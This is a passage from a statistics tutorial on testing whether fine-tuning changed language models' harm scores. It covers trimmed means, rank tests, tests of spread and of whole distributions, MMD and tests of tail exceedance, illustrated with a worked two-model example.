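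degrees of freedom = (dX + dY)² / (dX²/(hX − 1) + dY²/(hY − 1)).

The test uses the Winsorized variance because trimming removes the most extreme scores, which makes the ordinary variance of the remaining scores too small. Without trimming, h equals n, d becomes s²/n, and the test is Welch's t-test.

The case for trimming is strongest when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* compared the two tests in 50,000 simulated experiments per setting, with 100,000 users in each group and 1% trimmed from each end. The lognormal data had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1,000, and in the third setting 90% of the values were zero. The real effect was a 5% rise in the mean.

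| Data | False positives, Welch | False positives, Yuen | Detects the rise, Welch | Detects the rise, Yuen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.9% | 4.8% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Lognormal | 3.1% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 64.7% |
| Lognormal with 90% zeros | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.9% | 28.6% |

Trimming reduced the effect from 0.25 to 0.066 in the lognormal data and to 0.024 in the data with many zeros. It still increased power because the standard error fell about 50-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second.

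Trimming can't produce a gain this large on harm scores. The simulated standard deviation was 200 times the mean, while a score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.05 has a standard deviation of at most 0.218, a little over four times the mean. In *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables*, Fagerland, Sandvik and Mowinckel (2011) see no obvious benefit from a trimmed mean or a median on scales with only a few possible values, since such scales have no outliers. The simulated treatment also raised both the trimmed and untrimmed means, whereas fine-tuning can move them in opposite directions.

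The false-positive rates in the table come from groups with identical distributions, so they don't test unequal variances. Yuen's formula allows for unequal variances as Welch's does, but skewness can still distort the reference distribution if the trimmed scores remain asymmetric. Keselman, Wilcox and colleagues therefore studied versions with a further correction. One applies a skewness transformation, such as Johnson's or Hall's, to the trimmed statistic, using the third central moment of the Winsorized scores. Another replaces the t distribution with a bootstrap-t based on Yuen's statistic. *The Effects of Differential Between-Group Skewness* (Mills, 2014) includes both kinds in a comparison of methods for groups that differ in skewness, which is the usual situation after fine-tuning. These corrections make the p-value more accurate, but the test still compares trimmed means.

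### A model that looks safer after trimming

Wilcox and others often use 20% trimming. In the two-model example, suppose the samples have exactly the expected counts, so the baseline has 100 scores of 0 and 100 of 0.1, and the fine-tuned model has 190 scores of 0 and 10 of 1. Each sample has 200 scores, so g is 40 and h is 120.

Trimming the baseline leaves 60 zeros and 60 scores of 0.1, so the trimmed mean is 0.05. Winsorizing changes nothing, because both extremes survive the trimming. The sum of squared deviations is 200 × 0.05² = 0.5, and dX = 0.5 / (120 × 119) = 0.000035. Trimming the fine-tuned sample removes all ten ones along with 30 zeros from the top and 40 from the bottom. Its trimmed mean and Winsorized variance are both 0. The statistic is

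t = (0 − 0.05) / √0.000035 = −8.45,

with 119 degrees of freedom. The test gives overwhelming evidence that the fine-tuned model is safer, after discarding every harmful answer it gave. Neither extension helps. The Winsorized scores have no skewness to correct, and a resample would need more than 40 ones before any of them survived trimming.

If the fine-tuned sample had 40 ones instead of 10, Yuen's t would still be −8.45, even though the sample's mean would be 0.2, four times the baseline's, and Welch's t would be +5.2.

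Trimming less doesn't reliably solve the problem:

| Trimmed from each end | Ones that survive | Fine-tuned trimmed mean | Yuen's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Welch's test) | 10 | 0.050 | 0.0 |
| 1% | 8 | 0.041 | −0.6 |
| 4% | 2 | 0.011 | −2.3 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | −12.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | −8.5 |

The baseline's trimmed mean is 0.05 in every row. The statistic is more extreme with 5% trimming than with 20% because more baseline scores remain, which makes the standard error smaller. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* recommends trimming 0.1% or 1% when simulations aren't practical, and warns that heavy trimming of data with many zeros can leave only zeros in both groups. This can easily happen in safety evaluations. If both models refuse more than 80% of the prompts, 20% trimming makes both means and both variances 0, so the statistic is undefined.

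### When the typical prompt is the right target

Trimming can be defended as a good way to answer a different question, whether typical answers have changed. In the example, a typical fine-tuned answer is milder than a typical baseline answer. A developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning has made ordinary answers ruder or more careless may not want a few severe failures to determine the test result.

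Trimming also reduces the effect of occasional judge errors. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, but the judge wrongly scores four of the 200 fine-tuned answers as 1, when two should have scored 0 and two 0.1. The fine-tuned mean rises from 0.05 to 0.069, and Welch's t is 1.78, with a one-sided p-value of 0.04 for an increase in harm. With 20% trimming, the trimmed means differ by only 0.0017 and Yuen's t is 0.2.

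However, four real failures would produce the same scores as four judge errors, and trimming would hide those failures too. A tester who suspects the judge can read the highest-scoring answers, usually only a few, and correct any errors in their scores. This takes a little work but keeps the real failures in the data.

A trimmed mean therefore suits questions about typical behavior, if the tester examines severe answers separately. It is the wrong measure for judging whether a model is safe to release or for estimating total expected harm, because it does not reflect how far the worst scores exceed the highest score kept. The tester should choose the measure and the trimming share before seeing the scores, since the table shows how much the share can matter.

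### The Mann–Whitney test

Rank tests keep every answer but ignore how far apart the scores are. The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, pools the nX baseline and nY fine-tuned scores and ranks them from lowest to highest, giving tied scores their average rank. If R is the sum of the fine-tuned ranks, the statistic is

U = R − nY(nY + 1)/2.

U counts the pairs in which the fine-tuned score is higher, with ties as one half, so U / (nX nY) estimates the relative effect. (The signed-rank test is a different test, for paired scores.)

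The p-value comes from the assumption that the two distributions are equal. The fine-tuned ranks are then a random draw from all N = nX + nY ranks, and U has a mean of nX nY / 2 and a variance of

(nX nY / 12) × (N + 1 − Σ(k³ − k) / (N(N − 1))),

where the sum covers every group of k tied scores. With the expected counts in the two-model example, there are 290 zeros, 100 scores of 0.1 and 10 ones. U is 11,500, against 20,000 under the null hypothesis, and its standard error is 898. The standardized statistic is −9.5, which is again overwhelming evidence in the direction of "safer".

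When two score distributions differ, Mann–Whitney can correctly reject the hypothesis that they are equal, but the result can mislead people who read it as a statement about means or medians. *Performance of five two-sample location tests for skewed distributions with unequal variances* (2009) examines this interpretation. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains that Mann–Whitney tests equal medians if the distributions differ only in location, but that a difference in spread can produce a small p-value even when the means and medians are equal. Fine-tuning rarely changes location alone, so a small p-value may not reflect a change in the mean or median score.

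One of the two sources of the distortion is that the relative effect can differ from one half even when the means and medians agree, as in the two-model example. This can happen without ties. In *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, Oku (2026) constructs two continuous distributions with equal medians whose relative effect is about 0.73.

The other source is the variance formula, which can be wrong even when the relative effect is exactly one half. For example, suppose the baseline always scores 0.1 and the fine-tuned model scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. With 200 scores per model, the nominal 5% test rejects about 14% of the time. Neither equal sample sizes nor more data fixes this. In simulations with normal data and unequal spreads, *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* found too many rejections at every sample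 size when the groups were equally large. When one group was twice as large, the test rejected far too often if the larger group had the smaller spread, and far too rarely if it had the larger spread. A tester with many baseline scores and few fine-tuned ones is likely to get too many rejections.

Published error rates for the Mann–Whitney test often combine the effects of a wrong variance and a relative effect that isn't one half. *Analyzing lognormal data* isolates the variance error, because its simulated groups had equal geometric means, which for lognormal data implies a relative effect of one half. The test still rejected too often when the spreads differed, and more so when the sample sizes differed too. *Robustness of statistical methods* cites an error rate of 49.1% for lognormal data with unequal variances, which is too high for a wrong variance to explain. If the relative effect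 is one half, the variance of its estimate is at most 1/(4m), where m is the smaller sample size. Without ties, the test assumes about 1/(6m) when the samples are equal in size and about 1/(12m) when the other sample is much larger. In large samples, this error can raise a 5% error rate to at most about 11% in the first case and 26% in the second. Most of the 49.1% must therefore come from a relative effect that wasn't one half, as happens when two lognormal distributions have equal means and unequal variances.

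Researchers often choose the test because their scores aren't normal. Mehmetcik (2026), in *The Shibboleth Effect*, gives this reason for using it on a judge's 0-to-1 ratings of language models' diplomatic statements. Non-normal scores may call for a skew correction or a bootstrap, but they aren't a reason to care about the relative effect rather than the mean. Mehmetcik also reports Cliff's delta, which is twice the relative effect minus one, so readers can see what the test measured. In the two-model example, Cliff's delta would be −0.425.

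### The Brunner–Munzel test

The Brunner–Munzel test addresses the variance error. Its null hypothesis is a relative effect of one half, and it allows unequal variances, different shapes and ties. Oku likens its relation to the Mann–Whitney test to that of Welch's test to Student's. The resemblance is closer than it looks from the usual formulas, because the calculation amounts to applying Welch's standard error to a new set of numbers.

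1. For each baseline score, find the share of fine-tuned scores below it, counting ties as one half. For each fine-tuned score, find the share of baseline scores below it in the same way. These shares are called placements.
2. The average placement of the fine-tuned scores is the estimated relative effect.
3. Let a be the sample variance of the baseline placements divided by nX, and b the sample variance of the fine-tuned placements divided by nY. The statistic is

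W = (estimated relative effect − ½) / √(a + b).

4. Compare W with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom come from the Welch–Satterthwaite formula, with these values of a and b.

In the two-model example, baseline scores of 0 and 0.1 have placements of 0.475 and 0.95, and fine-tuned scores of 0 and 1 have placements of 0.25 and 1. The fine-tuned placements average 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.2875. The standard error is 0.0204, so W is −10.4, with 353 degrees of freedom. A 95% interval for the relative effect runs from 0.25 to 0.33. The Mann–Whitney variance can't provide such an interval, as *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* points out.

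When the baseline always scores 0.1 and the fine-tuned model scores 0 or 1, the Brunner–Munzel test rejects 5.6% of the time, compared with 14% for Mann–Whitney. In the lognormal simulations with equal geometric means, Brunner–Munzel's error rate stayed near 5% once each group had about ten scores. *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test* (Karch, 2021) recommends Brunner–Munzel as the default nonparametric test.

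The Brunner–Munzel test is less dependable in small samples and at strict significance levels. In simulations with normal data, Oku found too many false positives in small samples and suggested a permutation version when either group has fewer than about ten scores. But on a scale of 0, 1 and 2 with ten scores per group, Fagerland and colleagues found that the permutation version rejected between 6.5% and 9.8% of the time, so it isn't a safe remedy for coarse ratings. A newer alternative, the C² test by Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner, uses an unbiased variance estimate that remains valid with ties, and shrinks the statistic when the relative effect is far from one half. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (Brunner and Konietschke, 2024) derives this kind of variance estimate. According to Oku, the C² test stays accurate at a significance level of 0.005, where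 Brunner–Munzel does not, but needs at least 15 scores per group. In the two-model example, the signed version of its statistic is −9.4.

A simulation study by Fagerland and colleagues appears to support using Brunner–Munzel as a test of means. They used scales with three to six possible values, which resemble 1–5 harm ratings, and counted an error rate as nonrobust if it fell outside 4% to 6%. Error rates were nonrobust in 34% of the settings for Mann–Whitney, 6.8% for Welch's test and 1.8% for Brunner–Munzel. With 100 scores in each group, the power of Welch's test and Brunner–Munzel differed by less than 3% on the three- and four-value scales.

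However, the study never tested a case where the means were equal but the relative effect was not one half, because whenever two different distributions had equal means, both were symmetric around the same center. In the two-model example, Brunner–Munzel would reject in almost every evaluation even though the means are equal. Fagerland and colleagues prefer the difference in means for bounded scales because it is more specific and easier to interpret than the relative effect.

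### How much harm the reversal can hide

The sign reversal in the two-model example occurs over a range of proportions. Suppose the baseline stays fixed and a share p of the fine-tuned scores are 1 and the rest 0. Mean harm rises above the baseline's 0.05 once p exceeds 5%. With 20% trimming, the fine-tuned mean is (p − 0.2)/0.6 once p exceeds 20%, and it reaches 0.05 only when p is 23%. The relative effect is p + (1 − p)/4, which reaches one half only when p is one third. If a fine-tuned model gave maximally harmful answers to 30% of prompts, its mean harm would be six times the baseline's, but both rank tests would still favor it in large samples.

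This result occurs only when many mildly harmful scores fall and a smaller number of scores rise by much more. If the baseline refuses everything and scores 0 throughout, no scores can fall. Ten new high scores in 200 answers then give a relative effect of 0.525 and a Mann–Whitney statistic of +3.2, which correctly indicates more harm. Rank tests are therefore fairly safe for a baseline that almost never scores above zero, but risky for toxicity probabilities, where most answers have a small positive score that fine-tuning might lower. A 20% trimmed mean would miss the ten high scores in either case.

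A tester can detect the reversal by reporting the difference in means next to the relative effect and checking whether they point in opposite directions.

### Mann–Whitney on harm ratings from 1 to 5

Machado and colleagues applied the Mann–Whitney test to a judge's ratings of answers to 520 harmful prompts. One of their comparisons is close to a test of fine-tuning. It compares a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained on example conversations with the same model after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The two versions differed significantly in all but one of the illustrated comparisons, which covered several ways of altering the prompts to get past the models' safeguards.

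Under one of these settings, the judge rated 96% of the earlier model's answers at 3 or above, and 12% of the later model's. These shares are enough to show that the mean rating and the relative effect both fell. The earlier model's mean can't be below 2.9, and the later model's can't be above 2.4. The shares and the p-value don't establish that the worst answers, those rated 5, became rarer, because neither shows how many 5s each model received.

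The paper's tables place the rank test's p-value next to the share of unsafe answers, so readers can mistake it for a test of the difference between those shares, especially when the shares are close. For the DPO model, the tables list 61 unsafe answers out of 520 with a safety instruction in the prompt and 54 without it, and a p-value of 0.95. A test of the shares would give about 0.49. The rank test uses all the ratings, and differences elsewhere on the rating scale must have offset most of the gap in unsafe answers, so the 0.95 is little evidence about the unsafe share.

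The Mann–Whitney p-values also assume that the two sets of ratings are independent, although both models answered the same 520 prompts. The comparison involves only one model before and after one further training run, so a significant result shows that these two versions differ on prompts of this kind, but it can't show that DPO generally makes models safer than training on examples does.

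## Tests for spread and for the whole distribution

In the two-model example, the trimmed-mean and rank tests favor the fine-tuned model despite its severe answers. Those answers raise the variance from 0.0025 to 0.0475, so a test of spread might detect the new harm, depending on how it measures spread.

### Variances and distances from the center

The variance-ratio F-test divides one sample variance by the other:

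F = sY² / sX².

If both sets of scores are normal with equal variances, F follows an F distribution with nY − 1 and nX − 1 degrees of freedom. With 200 scores per model, a two-sided 5% test rejects equal variances when F is above 1.32 or below 0.76, and F in the example is 19.

The test is unreliable for harm scores. OpenStax's *Test of Two Variances* warns that the test's p-values can be too high or too low if the scores are not normal, and a technical paper by the software company Minitab describes the test as unsuitable for most practical uses. A sample variance varies more from one sample to the next when the scores have higher kurtosis. Kurtosis is 3 for normal scores and 18 for the fine-tuned scores, so the logarithm of the variance ratio between two samples from the fine-tuned model varies about three times as much as the test assumes. With two such samples of 200 scores each, the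 nominal 5% test would reject about half the time.

*The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances on Statistical Theory* (Gastwirth, Gel and Miao, 2010) reviews the alternatives. Box and Anderson multiplied the statistic from Bartlett's test of equal variances, which assumes normal data, by 2/(kurtosis − 1). In the example, this correction reduces the statistic from 330 to about 21, still far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. But the correction uses a single kurtosis estimate for both models, and fine-tuning can change the kurtosis. The estimate also varies a lot in small samples.

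Levene's test, from 1960, avoids estimating kurtosis. It replaces each score with its absolute distance from its sample's mean and compares the average distances. For two models, this is Student's t-test on the distances. Brown and Forsythe later measured the distances from the median instead. Class notes from the University of Vermont apply the median version to cholesterol reductions in two groups of 14 mice on different diets. The standard deviations were 6.1 and 9.2, and the average distances from the median were 4.9 and 6.5. The t-statistic was 0.80, with a p-value of 0.43.

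Levene also considered squared distances from the mean, which estimate the variance directly. The next table compares these tests. Its false-rejection rates are for two samples of 200 scores, both from the fine-tuned model, at a nominal rate of 5%.

| Test | Baseline | Fine-tuned | Result in the example | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | F = 19 | 50% |
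| Levene, distance from the mean | 0.05 | 0.095 | t = 3.2 | 33% |
| Brown–Forsythe, distance from the median | 0.05 | 0.05 | t = 0 | 5% |
| Squared distance from the mean | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | t = 3.2 | 6% |

Levene's test rejects too often because an extra score of 1 increases the average distance from the mean in two ways. It adds one large distance, and it raises the mean, which increases the distances of the many zeros. The standard error accounts only for the first effect. Gastwirth and colleagues note that simulation studies support using the median version instead, which is less sensitive to skewness.

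In the two-model example, however, Brown–Forsythe doesn't detect any change, because it tests whether the average distances from the median are equal. Every baseline score lies 0.05 from the sample median of 0.05, while 95% of the fine-tuned scores equal their median of 0 and 5% lie 1 away from it. The average distance is 0.05 for both models, so more prompts would not help, even though the variances are very different.

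The Brown–Forsythe test has a further limitation for models that refuse most prompts. If more than half of each model's scores are 0, both medians are 0 and each score's distance from the median is the score itself, so the test becomes exactly Student's test of equal means. Gastwirth and colleagues note that it is also conservative with ten or fewer scores per group, because an odd-sized sample always contains a distance of zero.

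To compare variances, a tester can therefore apply Welch's test to the squared distances. This test is still approximate, because a few severe answers determine its standard error.

### Combining location and spread

Lepage's test combines the Mann–Whitney test with the Ansari–Bradley test, a rank test of spread. Ansari–Bradley pools all N scores, sorts them and assigns ranks from both ends. The lowest and highest scores get rank 1, the next lowest and next highest get rank 2, and so on towards the middle. C is the sum of the fine-tuned model's ranks. A small C means that its scores tend to lie at the extremes. If the distributions are equal, N is even and there are no ties, C has

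mean = nY(N + 2)/4

variance = nX nY (N² − 4) / (48(N − 1)).

Lepage's statistic standardizes the Mann–Whitney U and C, squares both and adds them:

L = (U − mean of U)² / variance of U + (C − mean of C)² / variance of C.

For continuous scores and large samples, L follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the 5% cut-off is 5.99.

Cucconi's test uses squared ranks instead. It standardizes the sum of the fine-tuned model's squared ranks, counted from the lowest score, as A, and the same sum counted from the highest score as B. The statistic is

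(A² + B² − 2ρAB) / (2(1 − ρ²)),

where ρ is the correlation between A and B when the distributions are equal. The 5% cut-off is about 3.0. Both tests can detect a change in location, in spread or in both, but neither test's statistic indicates the direction.

In the two-model example, Lepage's statistic is about 152 and Cucconi's is about 130, so both tests reject the null hypothesis overwhelmingly. But the Ansari–Bradley part of Lepage's statistic wrongly indicates that the fine-tuned model's scores are less spread out than the baseline's. C is 22,393, which is 7.9 standard errors above the expected 20,100. The 290 zeros in the pooled sample reach past the middle of the ranking, so their average Ansari–Bradley rank is 118. The baseline's 100 scores of 0.1 average only 60.5, and the ten scores of 1 average 5.5. The scores of 0.1 therefore count as fairly extreme, and the ten scores of 1 can't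 outweigh them.

Hussain and Tsagris (2025), in *Enhanced Lepage-type test statistics for location-scale shifts with right-skewed data*, point out that the Ansari–Bradley test requires equal medians, and fine-tuning can change the median. They replace the variance formulas for U and C with estimates from the data. In simulations with five families of right-skewed distributions, they report 10–25% more power than the classical Lepage test. Their distributions were all continuous, so the results don't cover scores with many ties. Their variance estimate for C uses the ranks of only one sample, so the result depends on the order of the samples. In the example, the Ansari–Bradley part is 9.4 standard errors from its mean with one order and 8.0 with the other.

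Ties also affect Lepage's cut-off, which assumes that U and C are uncorrelated. With the ties in the example, their correlation is −0.98, because both mainly separate the zeros from the 0.1s. Two identical models that produced this mixture of scores would have L above 5.99 about 8% of the time. Permutation p-values, described earlier, avoid this problem.

### Comparing whole distributions

Tests of the whole distribution compare F_X(t) and F_Y(t), the shares of baseline and fine-tuned scores at or below t. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between them:

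D = max |F_Y(t) − F_X(t)|.

With 200 scores per model, the 5% cut-off is about 1.36 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.136. In the two-model example, D is 0.45, so the test rejects easily. This gap occurs at a score of 0, where the fine-tuned model has 95% of its scores and the baseline has 50%. For thresholds from 0.1 up to 1, the gap is only 0.05. The extra zeros, which are an improvement, therefore cause the rejection, and the test would reject even if no answers had become severe.

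The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is most sensitive near the middle of the distribution, where sample shares vary most and large gaps are most common. Ties make the usual cut-off too strict. With yes-or-no labels, if two identical models each gave harmful answers to half the prompts, the test would reject only 0.6% of the time. If the baseline always scores 0 and 10 of 200 fine-tuned answers score 1, the largest gap, D, is 0.05, far below the cut-off, but the permutation p-value is about 0.002.

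The Anderson–Darling test gives the tails more weight. Let H be the share of the pooled scores at or below a given score, and h the share exactly equal to it. For scores with ties, one form of the statistic is

A² = (nX nY / N) × Σ h (F_Y − F_X)² / (H(1 − H)),

where the sum covers every distinct score except the highest. The denominator is small near either end, which gives gaps there more weight. In the example, the weight 1/(H(1 − H)) is about 5 at a score of 0 and 41 at 0.1. But the squared gap is 81 times larger at 0, so the harmful end still contributes only 3% of the total. The usual 5% cut-off for continuous scores is 2.49. With yes-or-no labels and few harmful answers, this form of the test exceeds it about 11% of the time when the models are identical, so it also needs a permutation p-value.

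Epps–Singleton compares averages of cos(tx) and sin(tx) over the scores x, at two frequencies t. Together, these averages describe the characteristic function, which determines the whole distribution if calculated at every frequency. If d is the list of four differences between the models' averages and S is the estimated covariance matrix of √N d, the statistic is

W = N d′S⁻¹d.

The Epps-Singleton statistic, W, follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom in large samples, and the test doesn't require continuous scores. It compares the two samples' empirical characteristic functions, usually at frequencies of 0.4 and 0.8 divided by half the interquartile range of the pooled scores. If more than three quarters of the pooled scores are 0, this range is 0 and the test fails unless the tester chooses another scale. In the two-model example the range is 0.1, so the test works,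 but W has only two degrees of freedom because there are only three distinct scores. W is about 210, and the ten scores of 1 contribute about 10 of that.

Energy distance uses the distances between scores:

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X′ and Y′ are further independent scores from the same models. It also equals twice the area under (F_Y − F_X)². A gap therefore counts more if it extends over a wide range of scores. The gap of 0.05 in the example extends from 0.1 to 1, nine times as far as the gap of 0.45, and contributes 10% of the total.

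| Test | Value in the example | Usual 5% cut-off | Share from the harmful end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.45 | 0.136 | none |
| Anderson–Darling | 76 | 2.49 | 3% |
| Epps–Singleton | 210 | 5.99 (two degrees of freedom) | 5% |
| Energy distance | 0.045 | set by permutation | 10% |

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) generalizes energy distance. It replaces distances with a kernel k, a function that measures the similarity of two observations:

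MMD = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

If k is the negative distance −|x − y|, the MMD is the energy distance. A common choice for numbers is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/(2b²)), where the bandwidth b sets the distance at which two scores count as clearly different. The choice of bandwidth can matter more than the choice of test. With b = 0.05, moving half of all scores from 0.1 to 0 gives an MMD 86 times as large as moving 5% of them from 0 to 1. With b = 0.5, the ratio is only 2.3. Testers often set b to the median distance between pairs of pooled scores, but 59% of pairs in the example are tied, so the median is 0 and the kernel is undefined. For harm scores, it is better to fix a bandwidth in advance based on which differences in harm matter.

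### The shift function

When a whole-distribution test rejects, the tester still needs to find out where the scores changed. The shift function subtracts each baseline quantile from the matching fine-tuned quantile. For the two-model example, the population values are:

| Quantile | Baseline | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.9 |

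The table shows both changes and their directions. The average of the shift function over all quantiles equals the difference in means, which here is −0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.

Testers often calculate only the deciles, from 0.1 to 0.9. In this example, the deciles would show no change in the lower half of the scores and an improvement in the upper half. A safety evaluation therefore needs quantiles well above 0.9, even though they depend on few answers.

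The tester can measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap interval for each difference, corrected for the number of quantiles. These intervals can be unstable when scores have few possible values. With 200 fine-tuned scores, the sample 0.96 quantile is 1 in about 67% of evaluations and 0 in the rest, so the estimated difference is usually either +0.9 or −0.1. At the 0.99 quantile, the fine-tuned value is 1 in more than 99% of evaluations. Comparing several neighboring quantiles is therefore more informative than comparing one.

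### Hallucination scores after noisy fine-tuning

*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Epps–Singleton test to compare score distributions before and after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned five small models on 832 simple question-and-answer pairs while adding random noise to the models' internal activations. They then collected five answers to each of 208 test prompts and used Grok 3 to check the answers for hallucinations (false or misleading statements).

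They compared 29 noisy versions with their base models and adjusted the p-values for multiple comparisons using Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. In the paper's tables, 28 of the comparisons are significant, with W between 11.7 and 94. The exception is a version of Gemma 3, with W = 7.7 and a p-value of 0.105, although the paper's text describes all the results as significant.

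These results are good evidence that the scores changed, but they don't show that the noise caused the change. The base models had not been fine-tuned on the question-and-answer pairs, so each comparison combines the effects of the training data and the noise. For the smallest Llama model, the overall score, where higher is better, was 48.6% for the base model, 54.0% after fine-tuning without noise, and 52.4% to 55.8% with noise. On questions about famous athletes, the score fell from 74.6% to 30.6% without noise and to about 27–32% with it. Most of the change therefore probably came from ordinary fine-tuning. Testing the noisy versions against the version without noise would have isolated the effect of the noise.

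The p-values also don't show whether a model improved. The four noisy versions of Gemma 3 scored between 43.8% and 54.6% overall, compared with 50.6% for the base model. A shift function for each comparison would have shown whether scores had changed on the typical prompts or on the worst ones.

### Testing text instead of harm scores

A tester can also compare the text of the answers, without a harm judge. *Model Equality Testing* does this with MMD. Its main kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word), and is zero for answers to different prompts. The test therefore rejects when answers from different models match less often than answers from the same model.

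In experiments with 25 prompts from Wikipedia and ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that used lower numerical precision or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) to their text. It also detected fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples with a very low learning rate, the test could distinguish it from the original on Wikipedia prompts with a power above 50% after one pass through the data, even when the training data was code. The researchers also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers from a different distribution than Meta's released weights.

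These differences don't necessarily make a model better or worse. On a coding benchmark, the MMD between two versions of a model explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs had a large MMD but similar accuracy because both versions failed in different ways, such as one giving incorrect code and the other producing nonsense.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method that compares the meaning of answers instead of their exact tokens. The method has four steps.

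1. Sample the same number of answers before and after a change to the prompt or the model.
2. Convert each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the similarity of pairs of answers.
3. Compare the similarities between pairs of original answers with those between original and new answers. The default measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
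4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups to calculate a p-value.

They tested the method by telling models to answer a healthcare question in different roles. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly. Of the other four roles, the comedian and the conference reviewer changed them significantly, but the child and the robot from the future did not. They also compared several models with GPT-4 on the same prompt and found significant differences for only two, SmolLM and Llama 3.1. As they point out, a failure to reject means only that the chosen similarity measure did not detect a shift.

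The results depended heavily on the distance measure and the embedding. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with Jensen–Shannon divergence, but all four did with energy distance. Yet the paper's summary describes the significance decisions as consistent across distance measures. For GPT-3.5, the default embedding gave no significant effect for any medical role, while each of three alternatives gave significant effects for all four. A tester should therefore fix the embedding and distance measure in advance. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that these choices need clearer guidelines.

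Tests on text and tests on harm scores detect different changes. Fine-tuning that made refusals shorter could change the text of every answer while leaving every harm score at 0. A text test would correctly reject equality, but that wouldn't be evidence of harm. A few dangerous answers, meanwhile, may have little effect on the average similarity between thousands of texts. Text tests are more useful for checking whether a provider has changed a model without notice, or for finding unexpected changes that a harm judge wouldn't score.

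One can also combine the two approaches. *Model Equality Testing* notes that if the kernel uses only whether an answer passes an automatic check, the test compares accuracy. If the kernel uses the harm score instead, MMD measures the squared difference in mean harm on each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Squared differences can't cancel, so this version can detect harm that moves from one set of prompts to another, as in the earlier example of medical and weapons prompts.

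## Tests for the most harmful answers

In the two-model example, the ten scores of 1 have little effect on the results of whole-distribution tests. A tester can check for the most harmful answers directly by counting the scores above a threshold, averaging the worst scores, or modelling how quickly scores become rarer as severity increases.

### Counting scores above a threshold

The simplest tail test replaces each score with a yes-or-no label for whether it exceeds a fixed threshold. *BEAVER* (2025) counts an answer as toxic if the Detoxify classifier scores any opening part of it at 0.5 or higher. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) counts an answer as harmful if a judge rates it above 50 on a 0–100 scale. The first rule includes scores exactly at the threshold and the second doesn't, so a tester should also decide in advance whether to include them.

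Fisher's exact test then compares the two exceedance rates. Suppose k of the N pooled scores exceed the threshold. If the two models have the same exceedance rate, any k of the N scores are equally likely to be the high ones, so the probability that exactly j of them come from the fine-tuned model is

C(nY, j) × C(nX, k − j) / C(N, k),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The one-sided p-value adds these probabilities from the observed count upwards.

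In the two-model example, all ten scores above the threshold of 0.5 come from the fine-tuned model, so the p-value is (200/400) × (199/399) × … × (191/391), or about 0.0009. If the baseline sample has no scores above the threshold, five from the fine-tuned model are enough for significance at the one-sided 5% level. About 97% of evaluations would contain at least five.

When 8% of the fine-tuned scores are ones, the two-sided Fisher's test detects the change 99.9% of the time, compared with 28% for Welch's test and 40% for Hall's correction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tests of the mean have to distinguish a mean of 0.08 from one of 0.05, while Fisher's test has to distinguish 8% ones from none. Fisher's test would reject just as often if the milder answers had improved so much that mean harm fell.

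Fisher's test is conservative when severe answers are rare. With 200 prompts per model, if both models exceed the threshold on 1% of prompts, a one-sided test at the nominal 5% level rejects the null hypothesis in only about 0.8% of evaluations.

A p-value doesn't show how large the change is, so the tester also needs an interval for the difference in rates. Newcombe's method starts with a Wilson interval for each model. For an observed rate p and n scores, the Wilson limits are

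(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% coverage. If l and u are the lower and upper limits, the interval for the difference runs

from (pY − pX) − √((pY − lY)² + (uX − pX)²)

to (pY − pX) + √((uY − pY)² + (pX − lX)²).

In the example, the Wilson intervals are 0 to 1.9% for the baseline and 2.7% to 9.0% for the fine-tuned model. The difference is 5 percentage points, with an interval from 2.1 to 9.0. The usual normal interval, from 2.0 to 8.0, treats the baseline rate as exactly zero because the sample contains no severe answers.

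### When no severe answers appear

If a model's true exceedance rate is r, the probability of seeing no exceedances in 200 independent prompts is (1 − r)²⁰⁰. This probability is 5% when r is 1.49%, so seeing none is still consistent with a rate of up to about 1.5%, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit. With no exceedances in n prompts, 3/n is a good approximation to this limit. At 99% confidence, the limit for 200 prompts is 2.3%. *BEAVER* reports Clopper–Pearson limits at both levels.

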